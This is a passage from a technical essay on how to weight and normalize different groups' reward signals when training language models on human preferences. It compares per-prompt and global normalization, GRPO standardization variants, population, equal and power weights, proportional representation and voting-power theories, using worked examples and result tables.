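A further choice is whether to normalize each prompt separately or to use one scale for all prompts. With only two equally common answers to a prompt, separate normalization gives every group the same gap, so the sum becomes a weighted majority vote. In the 70–30 example above, the first answer would win whether the smaller group's gap was −3 or −300. Majority votes on pairs can also run in a circle, with a first answer beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues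 prove that every statistical method of this kind can produce such cycles when it normalizes each decision separately. They prefer a single scale, mainly because it allows a party to have more at stake in some decisions than in others. They concede that people would find such a scale hard to calculate, but a developer with a reward model can score answers to thousands of prompts and divide by

s_g = √( average over prompts of Var_y[r_g(x, y)] )

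This keeps, for example, a group's strong preferences about religious questions larger than its mild ones about recipes.

### Standardizing over sampled answers

Variance has to be calculated over a set of answers, and the obvious source is the reference model. A developer can sample many answers from it and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each group's rewards. This assumes that the answers the reference model tends to write are the right ones for measuring how much a group cares.

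The running example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If the reference model produces X, Y and Z equally often, the standard deviations are 0.41 for A and B and 0.47 for C, and X still wins under population weights. If it produces X and Y 49.5% of the time each and Z only 1%, C's standard deviation falls to 0.10, while A's and B's are 0.50. Standardizing then multiplies C's scores by about 10 and the others' by 2, so Z wins with a total of 1.73 to X's 1.21. C gains this influence because the reference model rarely produces Z, which C prefers, even though the groups' preferences and stated weights are the same in both cases.

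With few samples, C can instead have no influence on a training step. Eight answers from this reference model have a 92% chance of not including Z, in which case C's scores are all the same.

The best evidence on standardizing comes from training with several rewards. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which a "group" is a set of answers the current model gives to one prompt, not a set of people. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that rewards with a higher variance then dominate the training signal. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with that signal are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71, whatever the rewards'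 original units.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model.

| Model and target language | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, raw sum | Accuracy, standardized | Win rate, raw sum | Win rate, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
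| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 33.2% | 71.7% |

The raw sum lowered accuracy in all five cases. In one example, the Llama model answered a request for easy-to-read Japanese with a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Standardizing prevented the loss of accuracy and gave a higher win rate every time.

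These results show that scale can determine what a model learns, but not that equal variance is fair to groups of people. A translation has to be both accurate and readable, and a single judge can say which balance of the two is better, but no such judge exists when two groups want different answers.

Later methods change different parts of the calculation. *GDPO* (2026) also standardizes each reward before adding, then rescales the sum across the whole batch. With two sampled answers and two rewards, it gives a stronger signal when one answer is better on both rewards than when it is better on only one. Ordinary GRPO gives the same signal in both cases. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only the number the total is divided by. This stops large rewards from dominating the divisor but leaves the relative weights in the sum unchanged, so it would not correct a group's inflated scores.

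*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other even after standardizing. This is double counting when two rewards measure the same quality, but a sum of preferences should have this effect when the rewards represent two groups of people who want similar things.

### When some groups have more at stake

All of these methods face the objection that some people have more at stake than others. An answer about insulin doses matters more to people with diabetes than to curious readers, and a method that gives both groups the same spread on that prompt removes this difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a version of this objection for moral theories, that if a decision is unimportant under a theory, the calculation should presumably reflect that.

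The usual reply is that differences in stakes between groups cannot be inferred from comparisons. A fitted reward gap of 3 could come from a strong preference or from consistent raters, and more comparisons of the same kind would not separate the two. Raw scores do not preserve real stakes either, because they also depend on rater consistency and training settings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that one can normalize for fairness even when real differences exist, so that a person with extraordinarily strong preferences does not decide everything.

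The reply is a good argument against using raw scores, but it doesn't show that stakes are equal. It is also weaker for comparing topics within a group than for comparing groups. If a group's raters are about equally consistent on all topics, their comparisons show which topics matter most to them, and using a single scale for all prompts preserves that information.

Normalization also limits exaggeration. Park and colleagues note that people sometimes give extreme ratings to gain influence. In a Bradley–Terry model, raters could make their preferences look stronger by never choosing an answer they like slightly less. Fixing the range or variance removes the benefit of inflating every gap by the same factor, but other kinds of misreporting still work. In the running example with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, Z beats X by 0.55 to 0.50. If A's raters treat Z as no better than Y, A's range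 is still 0 to 1, but Z's total falls to 0.35 and X wins. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying unless it lets one party decide everything.

A developer who has other evidence that a group has more at stake on some prompts, such as medical need or the harm a wrong answer would do, can normalize the scores first and then raise that group's stated weight on those prompts. Others can then see and dispute the size of the adjustment, which they could not do if it came from a difference in how two reward models were trained.

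## Weighting groups by population

The main argument for population weights is that they let a developer train on group rewards while still counting every individual equally.

Suppose the target population has N members, N_g of them in group g, and write u_i for person i's utility from an answer. Suppose also that each group's reward is the mean utility of its members, r_g = (1/N_g) Σ_{i in g} u_i. With weights w_g = N_g/N, the group sizes cancel:

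Σ_g w_g r_g = Σ_g (N_g/N) · (1/N_g) Σ_{i in g} u_i = (1/N) Σ_i u_i

The weighted sum over groups equals the average utility of everyone in the population, with each of the N people given a weight of 1/N. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines utilitarian welfare as this average, the expected reward to a person drawn at random from the target population. The definition doesn't mention groups, which on this view are only a practical way to estimate the average from limited data.

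Any other weights count some people more than others, because each member of group g has a weight of w_g/N_g. In the running example, comparison-share weights give a member of B seven times the weight of a member of A, and equal weights give a member of C six times the weight of a member of A. A developer who uses either rule needs a reason for the ratio it produces.

### Splitting and merging groups

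Population weights make the final result an average over individuals, so redrawing the groups doesn't change it. Suppose a developer splits group A, with 60% of the population, into A₁ with 40% and A₂ with 20%. Before the split, A contributed 0.6 r_A. The two parts contribute 0.4 r_A₁ + 0.2 r_A₂, which is the same amount because r_A is two thirds of r_A₁ plus one third of r_A₂. Wu and Bodhwani point out that with equal weights, redrawing the groups can change the average. They add that population weights require everyone to belong to exactly one group. If one group is "rural people" and another is "Muslims", a rural Muslim counts twice.

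The result also depends on the group reward being a mean of utilities. It fails if the reward is a majority verdict. Suppose nine people, divided into three groups of three, choose between two answers, and four of them prefer the first. If the groups contain two, two and zero of its supporters, the first answer wins two of the three verdicts, and so two thirds of the weight. If they contain three, one and zero, it wins only one verdict. Political parties exploit the same effect when they redraw electoral districts. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers reduce judgments to majority votes before training, so the problem matters in practice.

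An ordinary fitted reward model gives a result between a mean and a majority verdict. In the earlier example, a group split 75–25 had an average gap of 2 but a fitted gap of 1.05. Fitting the two camps separately and weighting them by size would restore the gap of 2. Splitting the group would therefore nearly double its influence on this pair without changing anyone's preferences.

Rescaling group rewards can also distort the result. Suppose two thirds of a group value X at 1 and Y at 0, and the rest value X at 0 and Y at 1. The group means are 0.67 and 0.33. If the developer stretches these to run from 0 to 1, the group counts as though it unanimously preferred X. Scaling each person's utilities before averaging avoids this. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales every stakeholder's preference vector to length 1 and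 averages the results, which maximizes utilitarian welfare as measured by those scaled utilities. This method requires enough data to estimate each person's preferences separately.

Finally, the sample of raters may not represent the group. Suppose half of group B lives in cities and gets a utility of +1 from some answer, while the rural half gets −1. The true mean is 0. If 90% of B's raters live in cities, the estimate is 0.8, and B, correctly weighted at 0.3, adds 0.24 to that answer's total instead of 0. Splitting B into two groups with weights of 0.15 each would remove the error. But finer groups have fewer raters each, and Wu and Bodhwani advise splitting only as far as the data can support.

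### Which population

The argument for counting each person once does not determine who belongs to the population, and developers and researchers have chosen differently. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed its current users in 159 countries about their hopes and worries. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* instead selects a panel of raters to match demographic quotas and judges the trained model against principles written by a representative panel of Americans.

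ChatGPT shows how much the choice can matter. In February 2026 it had about 800 million weekly users, 100 million of them in India, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. India has about 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. China has about 1.4 billion, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

| Target population | India's weight | China's weight | Everyone else's weight |
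|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users, February 2026 | 12.5% | About 0% | 87.5% |
| Humanity | 18% | 17% | 65% |

Leaving China aside, suppose Indians prefer one answer by 1 point on average and everyone else prefers another by 0.18. Indians are 12.5% of users, so weighting by users gives 0.125 × 1 − 0.875 × 0.18 = −0.03, and the second answer wins. They are 18% of the world population, so weighting by population gives 0.18 × 1 − 0.82 × 0.18 = +0.03, and the first answer wins.

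Weights based on users can also change quickly. In November, an OpenAI executive said that India had become ChatGPT's largest market and that the number of users there had doubled since January, but he gave no totals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). If the January figure was close to 100 million, India now has about 200 million weekly users. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than 1 billion users in total, so India's share could be approaching 20%, above its share of the world's population. In that case, within a year, switching from user weights to world population weights would have gone from raising India's weight to slightly lowering it.

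The case for counting current users is that they have to live with the answers and a developer can reach them easily. But who uses a product depends partly on how well it already serves them. A model that suits its present users will probably attract more people like them, whose preferences then gain weight. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse, so this effect has not stopped ChatGPT from spreading. It may still reduce the weight of people whom the product serves badly, and people in countries where it is unavailable, which OpenAI also leaves out of its usage rankings, have no weight at all.

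Counting everyone affected would include people who never use the model, such as a tenant whose landlord asks it to draft an eviction notice. This seems the most natural choice for a utilitarian, who would count harm to nonusers too. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the affected people differ from one request to the next and nobody has a list of them. A country's adults are much easier to sample, and a government could defend counting only them on democratic grounds. That defense is weaker when people in other countries use the same model.

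Existing data covers humanity as a whole poorly, though that is the obvious target population for a product with a billion users. Giving India 18% of the weight would mostly increase the influence of Indians who already use chatbots and take part in online studies. ChatGPT's 100 million Indian users were about 7% of the country's population, and many were students.

### Small groups with strong needs

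Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and on each of 100 questions its members prefer one answer by 5 points of utility while everyone else prefers another by 1 point. The majority's answer has the higher average utility on every question, by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points. If the model always gives that answer, each member of the small group ends up 500 points worse off than if it had always given the group's preferred answer, and everyone else ends up 100 points better off.

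A utilitarian would reply that the sum already includes how much people care. If the group's members had cared more than nine times as much as everyone else, they would have won. Because they care only five times as much, serving them would take more from the other 90% than it would give the group. Raising the group's weight because of its strong needs would count those needs twice.

That reply relies on utilities, which comparisons measure poorly because they mix strength of preference with consistency. If the small group's true gap is 12, it should win 1.2 to 0.9. But if its members choose half as consistently as everyone else, their fitted gap is 6, and they lose 0.9 to 0.6.

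Even if utilities were measured perfectly, some people would object to adding them up. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, so population weights treat the two answers as equally good. Someone who prefers the first answer because nobody does badly under it is rejecting the practice of adding up utilities at all.

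A developer can keep population weights and still limit how badly any group does. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training methods that maximize average welfare subject to bounds on the harm to individuals or groups. When a bound on harm to group C affects the outcome, it works like extra weight on that group. The best policy under the bound also maximizes Σ w_g U_g + λU_C, where w_g is group g's population weight, U_g is its expected utility, and λ is just large enough to meet the bound. If group C would meet the bound without extra weight, λ is zero and everyone counts equally.

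The target population can also change from question to question. Wu and Bodhwani's formula for combining groups lets the weights depend on the question. If the target population for questions about insulin is the people who ask them, people with diabetes may be a majority of it, though they are a small minority of all users.

### Proportional weights and proportional outcomes

A group can have 40% of the weight and never get its way. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two groups and two answers. A share of 1/2 + ε of the population prefers the first answer, and the rest prefers the second, where ε can be arbitrarily small. RLHF without a KL penalty and Nash learning both then give the first answer every time. If ε changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the model switches completely to the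 second answer.

With a KL penalty, the policy shifts gradually from one group's answer to the other's as the groups' shares change, but it doesn't give each answer in proportion to its group's share. Suppose everyone gets a utility of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other, and the reference model gives both equally often. If the majority's share is p, the weighted sums differ by 2p − 1, and the best policy gives the majority's answer with probability σ((2p − 1)/β), where σ is the logistic function and β is the strength of the penalty.

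| Majority's share of the population | Majority's answer, β = 1 | Majority's answer, β = 0.1 | Majority's answer, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 69% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A heavy penalty (a high β) gives the minority more than its share of the population, while a light one gives it almost nothing. A β near 0.5 roughly matches the shares when the groups are almost equal in size, but matching a 90–10 split requires 0.36. Developers choose β for other reasons, so any match would be a coincidence.

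Kim and colleagues state what they want instead as an axiom, population-proportional representation. Let w_k be the share of people whose favorite answer is y_k. The policy must satisfy

π(y_k) ≥ α · w_k for every answer

where α is a positive number that may depend on the population's preferences. If α = 1, every answer appears exactly as often as people rank it first. Unpenalized RLHF and Nash learning fail the axiom for every α, because they can give zero probability to an answer that nearly half the population likes best.

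Taking turns, as described earlier, satisfies the axiom with α = 1, but it requires more information than comparisons provide. Suppose half the people rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair is tied, and b is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, every pair is still tied, but b is the favorite of half the people.

Kim and colleagues propose a method that uses an upper limit on w_k. Anyone whose favorite is y_k prefers it to every rival, so w_k can't exceed y_k's lowest win rate, which they call u_k. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to u_k, which guarantees α of at least 1/Σu_k. In the running example, if people always choose what they prefer and C's members split evenly between X and Y, the lowest win rates are 60% for X, 30% for Y and 40% for Z. Dividing by their sum gives X 46%, Y 23% and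 Z 31%. Each answer's probability is at least 77% of the share of people who rank it first. The utilitarian policy with β = 0.1 gave Y only 4%, although Y is the favorite of 30% of the population.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee proportional representation and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method's picks beat a random film in 60% of comparisons and had an α of 0.49. RLHF's picks won 78% of comparisons and had an α of 0.

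In their tests with a small language model, the difference between DPO and their method largely disappeared. They trained the model on simulated groups that disagreed about expertise, informativeness or style. DPO had an α of 0.52 for expertise, 0.14 for informativeness and 0.80 for style, against 0.54, 0.14 and 0.75 for their method at its most proportional setting. The theory predicts that training without a KL penalty collapses onto the majority's answer. DPO keeps the penalty, which may explain why it did not collapse.

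A utilitarian values proportional outcomes only for their effect on utility. In the two-answer case, always giving the majority's answer yields an average utility of p, the majority's share of the population. Giving each group's answer in proportion to its share yields p² + (1 − p)². The difference is about 0.01 when the majority has 51% and reaches its maximum of 0.125 when the majority has 75%. Matching population shares therefore loses little utility when the groups are nearly equal in size and have equal stakes, which is also when winner-takes-all outcomes seem hardest to justify.

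### Repeated decisions

A model answers many questions, so a group that loses on one may win on another. Researchers have studied this using linear scoring rules, where scoring vectors serve the same purpose as the preference vectors described earlier. Scaling people's scoring vectors to the same length and then averaging them amounts to maximizing the population-weighted sum of their scaled utilities.

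Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority wins under this rule when two groups disagree. They assume that options are equally likely to vary in every direction. Two groups whose vectors are at an angle φ then disagree on φ/180° of all pairs. If the minority's share is α, the average vector lies at an angle δ from the majority's, where

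tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a fraction δ/φ of the disputes, which is always less than α. The table gives the results for a 30% minority and the weight it would need to win 30% of disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won with a weight of 30% | Weight needed to win 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 32% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 37% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 47% |

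Proportional weights give nearly proportional outcomes when the groups mostly agree, but when the groups are almost opposed, a 30% minority needs close to half the weight to win its share. Feffer and colleagues also let each group misreport its preferences as a bloc. In any stable outcome where each group settles on a single report, the majority wins every dispute, because it can exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence.

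In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for a fixed scoring rule that does better. They require that a group that makes up a share α of the population agree with the resulting rankings on at least a fraction α of pairs, averaged over many decisions. The ordinary average can fail this requirement. If two groups have exactly opposite vectors, the average points the majority's way, and the minority disagrees with every ranking.

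Their solution is the angular mean, the vector that minimizes the population-weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. They prove that its angle to the vector of a group with share α is never more than (1 − α) × 180°. A group's agreement with the angular mean falls in proportion to the angle between them, so every group agrees with it on at least a fraction α of pairs. With two groups, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, where α is the minority's share, so the minority wins exactly its share of disputes. In effect, it gives the minority the weights in the table's last column. The model never randomizes, so which group wins depends on the question. The proof assumes the same even spread of options as Feffer and colleagues do. No fixed linear rule can guarantee proportionality within every batch of options, but the shortfall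 shrinks as batches grow.

Baharav and colleagues tested the rules on real preferences about food donations, kidney allocation and the Moral Machine's traffic dilemmas. They counted each voter as a separate type, though countries may be more natural groups for the Moral Machine. They then kept only the two features on which voters disagreed most. They report agreement relative to each voter's share. The lowest agreement of any voter, converted to plain percentages, was as follows.

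| Dataset | Voters | All features, any linear rule | Two features, ordinary average | Two features, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 | 58% | 10% | 15% |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | About 33% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 81% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

With all the features, the linear rules gave almost identical results because people's vectors were fairly similar. The angular mean helped only after the researchers selected for disagreement, and even then the worst-served voter in the kidney data agreed with less than 1% of the rankings. This still meets the requirement, which entitles one voter in 404 to only 0.25%. A random ranking would agree with each voter half the time, so the requirement protects large minorities much better than small ones.

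A more flexible method, which lowers a voter's weight as a ranking satisfies that voter, raised the lowest agreement to between 19% and 30% on the two-feature data. But it requires everyone's preferences at each decision, whereas a trained language model has to answer new requests with fixed parameters. Pooling the data does not replace such a method. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a single model performed much like a simple vote and leaned toward majority opinion, even though it was trained on 100 Moral Machine samples from each country.

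## Equal weights and the compromises between equal and population weights

Population weights count every person once, so anyone who prefers equal weights has to explain why groups should count as units. In the running example, equal weights make Z win instead of X. Several compromises exist for people who find both positions partly convincing.

### Groups as parties in their own right

The United Nations General Assembly and the US Senate give small members as many votes as large ones. Defenders of such rules usually argue that the members are parties to an agreement that each was free to refuse. A developer might see nations, language communities or religions the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because the raters from a community have not agreed to anything on its behalf.

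A more practical reason for equal weights is to protect small cultures. Suppose the target population consists of ten language communities, one of which makes up 1% of it. On a question about that community's history, its members prefer one answer by 5 points, and everyone else prefers another by 0.1. Population weights favor the majority's answer, because the community's preference contributes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and everyone else's contributes 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. Equal weights favor the community's answer, because the contributions become 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But equal weights would also give the community ten times its population share on questions about recipes or coding. If the aim is to let the community decide how the model describes that community's history, weights that vary by topic seem better.

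*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) also gives a formal argument for equal weights. It considers countries that vote repeatedly on yes-or-no questions, with each country equally likely to favor either side, whatever the others think. If the aim is to maximize how often the worst-off person gets the decision they want, every country should have the same weight. This result depends on the countries' independence. Equal weights protect a small group from one large group, but not from several groups that agree with each other. If groups A and B in the running example always took the same side, they would together hold two thirds of the weight, and C would lose every dispute in which the stakes were equal.

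Equal weights can also limit the damage from bad estimates. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the survey answers of demographic groups. Equal weights predicted national opinion slightly better than population weights, partly because the simulations were less accurate for groups with larger population weights.

### Averaging over a list of countries

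Developers can also end up with equal weights without choosing them. If a program stores one reward per group in a list, the obvious way to combine them is to take the mean.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, use such an average as one of their standard methods. In federated training, each group scores the model's answers on its own computers and sends only the scores to a central server, which keeps the underlying data private. Srewa and colleagues treated each country in a collection of Pew Research Center surveys as one group. The data has 2,554 multiple-choice questions and lists the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to predict these shares or to rank the options. A country's reward was higher the better the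 model's output matched that country's opinions, as estimated by a small separate model. The server's plain average was

r = (1/|G|) Σ r_g

where |G| is the number of countries. Within a country, every respondent counts equally toward the shares. Between countries, each inhabitant of country g gets a weight of 1/(|G| · N_g), where N_g is the country's population. Pew has surveyed both India, which has about 1.46 billion people, and Sweden, which has about 10.6 million. An equal average of countries gives each Swede about 138 times the weight of each Indian, however many other countries are in the list. If these were the only two countries, and Swedes preferred one answer by 1.1 points while Indians preferred another by 1 point, the Swedes' answer would win against the wishes of 99% of the people.

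Srewa and colleagues also propose an adaptive method. If the countries' rewards are far enough apart, it replaces the average with a formula that favors countries the model has served badly so far. Each country's weight is proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), where h_g is its past alignment score, so a country whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. This formula does not use population either.

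The adaptive method often made little difference. It uses the plain average whenever a fairness index, which measures how similar the countries' rewards are, reaches 0.9. When Srewa and colleagues used cosine similarity as the reward, the index was 0.99 at the end of training, so the adaptive method probably used the plain average most of the time. Both methods had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the countries' preferences, and 0.19 for the worst-served country. On the ranking task with a position-weighted reward, the adaptive method raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.47 to 0.45. The fairness index also gives every country equal weight, so it would not reveal a model that served India worse than a hundred million people elsewhere.

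### How splitting a group changes the result

The main weakness of equal weights is that the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose the developer splits group A into three subgroups with identical preferences. Each of the five groups now has a weight of 0.2. X's total is 3 × 0.2 = 0.60, because all three subgroups give it a reward of 1. Z's total is 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) = 0.52. X now beats Z, although nobody's preferences have changed.

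| Groups, equally weighted | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.60** |
| A split into two | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.55** |
| A split into three | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| A and B each split into three | 0.43 | 0.43 | **0.49** |
| B and C merged | **0.50** | 0.38 | 0.48 |

If B then splits too, Z wins again, but C's weight has fallen from a third to a seventh. Survey designers often combine small groups into a single "other" category, and the last row shows that merging C with B in this way also makes X the winner. Population weights give X 0.60 and Z 0.46 in every row.

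Supporters of equal weights can reply that nobody can split recognized groups at will. Germany can't become three countries to gain influence over a chatbot, and a developer who uses the United Nations' list of countries has no opportunity to adjust it. This is a good answer to the charge that equal weights invite manipulation, but the list is still just as arbitrary. The European Union has 27 member states and about 450 million people, so with one weight per country, each EU resident has on average about 88 times the weight of each Indian. If the EU counted as one group, the ratio would be about 3. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, linguistic, religious and cultural communities may also cross national borders, so a list of countries leaves some of them divided and others unrecognized.

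The reply does not work at all for groups that an algorithm finds by clustering raters with similar preferences. The developer usually sets the number of clusters, and choosing six instead of three could change which answer wins.

### Raising group size to a power

A developer can choose a point between equal and population weights with a single number:

w_g ∝ N_g^α, with α between 0 and 1

Setting α to 1 gives population weights, and 0 gives equal weights. Each member's weight is w_g/N_g, which is proportional to N_g^(α−1), so members of smaller groups each count for more whenever α is below 1. The table shows the effect on groups of 900, 90 and 10 people.

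| α | Group of 900 | Group of 90 | Group of 10 | Weight of a member of the smallest group, relative to one of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 23 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 90 |

In the running example, X wins if α is above about 0.61, and Z wins if it is lower.

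AI developers use this formula when they train models on many languages. English has far more text online than Icelandic, so a model trained on languages in proportion to the available text would learn little Icelandic. Google's multilingual BERT, released in 2018, sampled languages in proportion to their share of the text raised to the power 0.7. Facebook's XLM-R, from 2019, used 0.3. If one language has 1,000 times as much text as another, it is sampled about 126 times as often with an exponent of 0.7 and about 8 times as often with 0.3.

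The developers chose these exponents to get good performance on languages with little text without losing too much on the others, so the exponents are not evidence about fairness. N_g in their formula also measures the amount of text, not the number of people, so the method adjusts weights that are closer to comparison-share weights than to population weights.

Power weights reduce the splitting problem but do not remove it. Splitting a group into k equal parts multiplies its total weight, before rescaling, by k^(1−α). With α = 0.5, splitting A into three raises its weight by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3 under equal weights. Splitting can still change the winner. In the running example, Z scores 0.52 and X scores 0.47 under square-root weights, but if A is split into two parts, X scores 0.56 and Z scores 0.50.

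Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2011), in *Mathematical aspects of degressive proportionality*, prove that a group never loses total weight by splitting under any rule that gives smaller groups at least as much weight per person. Each part is smaller than the whole, so its weight per person is at least as high, and the parts together get at least as much weight as the whole did. They compare such rules to a progressive income tax, under which two people who pool their incomes never have more left after tax than they would separately. Only weights proportional to population ensure that splitting neither helps nor hurts a group.

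### Penrose's square-root rule

The best-known argument for a particular exponent comes from the theory of voting. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed a square-root rule for the UN General Assembly, as *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* recounts. He wanted to give every citizen of every country the same influence on decisions that delegates make on their behalf.

A citizen's influence here is the chance that changing their vote would change the final decision. It equals the chance that the country's delegate is decisive in the assembly, multiplied by the chance that the citizen is decisive within the country. With many countries and none dominant, the delegate's chance is roughly proportional to the delegate's weight. Penrose's rule assumes that citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, so a citizen's chance of being decisive among n voters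 is about 0.8/√n.

A voter has a 0.8% chance of being decisive in their own country's vote if the country has 10,000 voters, and a 0.08% chance if it has a million. The larger country's delegate therefore needs ten times the weight to make up for the difference, even though the country has a hundred times as many voters. In general, the chance is proportional to 1/√n in a country of n voters, so weights proportional to √n cancel the difference, as *Physics for fairer voting* (Życzkowski, Slomczyński and Zastawniak, 2006) explains.

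In practice, people do not vote independently. If they did, large electorates would have much closer results than small ones, because random differences average out. The winning margin, as a share of the votes, would be proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000 and found a best-fitting exponent of −0.16. They also found exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5 in five other sets of American and European elections, and they summarize the overall pattern as an exponent of about −0.1. Equal influence would then require weights proportional to about n^0.9, which are close to population weights.

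A simulation by Gelman and colleagues shows why the square-root rule fails for real elections. They removed the national swing from the presidential votes in each congressional district, then assigned the districts to states at random. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the rule predicts. Real elections differ because the same events and local circumstances influence many people in a state at once.

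Even a little agreement within a country is enough to undermine the rule. Koriyama and colleagues give the calculation. If n people's utilities each have variance σ² and every pair has covariance c, the variance of their total is

nσ² + n(n − 1)c

With a million people and no correlation, the standard deviation of the total is 1,000σ. With a correlation of just 0.01, it is about 100,000σ, and for large groups it grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Independence is an especially odd assumption for training on group rewards, because if the members' preferences were as unrelated as coin tosses, there would be no group preference to model.

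### Weights that reflect what a group has at stake

Barberà and Jackson start from total welfare instead of equal influence. In *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006), each country sends one delegate, who votes for or against a change. They look for the voting rule that maximizes everyone's expected utility, added together. If countries' preferences are independent of each other, and support for a change is on average as strong as opposition to it, the best weight for country g is

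w_g = E[ Σ u_i | g's delegate votes for the change ]

where u_i is what citizen i gains from the change, and the sum covers all citizens of g. The weight is the net benefit to the country that one can expect when its delegate votes yes. If 62% of citizens typically support the delegate's vote, 38% oppose it, and everyone cares equally, the weight is 24% of the population. A country whose citizens agree more, or care more, gets more weight for the same population.

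Population weights and square-root weights are both special cases. Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of independent blocks of people who think alike. If every country has the same number of blocks, the typical margin is the same share of the population in each country, so the best weights are proportional to population. If every block is the same size, such as a million people, larger countries have more blocks, and the disagreements between them partly cancel, so the best weights are roughly proportional to the square root of the population.

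Barberà and Jackson compared both versions with voting weights for the Council of the European Union, where each government has one delegate. The version with million-person blocks explained 96% of the variation in the weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000, compared with 81% for population. A later draft constitution proposed population weights. Barberà and Jackson think the truth is probably between the two versions, because the smallest countries seem to have fewer blocks than the largest, though perhaps not in proportion to their size.

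### Do these theories apply to group rewards?

In both theories, a delegate casts a single vote for the whole country, so a country split 51 to 49 casts the same vote as a unanimous one. A group reward can carry more information. If it is the mean of the members' utilities, population weights already pick the answer with the higher total utility, so they need no correction.

An example from Barberà and Jackson illustrates the difference. Three countries have one, one and three citizens. Each citizen is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of the others, and gains 1 if the preferred option wins or loses 1 if it doesn't. The first two rows of the table give Barberà and Jackson's results for delegates who vote with their country's majority. The last two rows extend the example to countries that report their citizens' mean utility.

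| What each country reports | Weights | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | 1, 1, 3 | 1.5 |
| Majority's choice | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Mean utility | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Mean utility | 1, 1, 3 | **1.875** |

When each country is represented by its majority vote, the large country should have only half its population weight, because a majority vote doesn't show the 2–1 split that often lies behind it. When each country is represented by its mean reward, a 2–1 split already lowers the reward from 1 to ⅓, so reducing the weight as well would discount the split twice.

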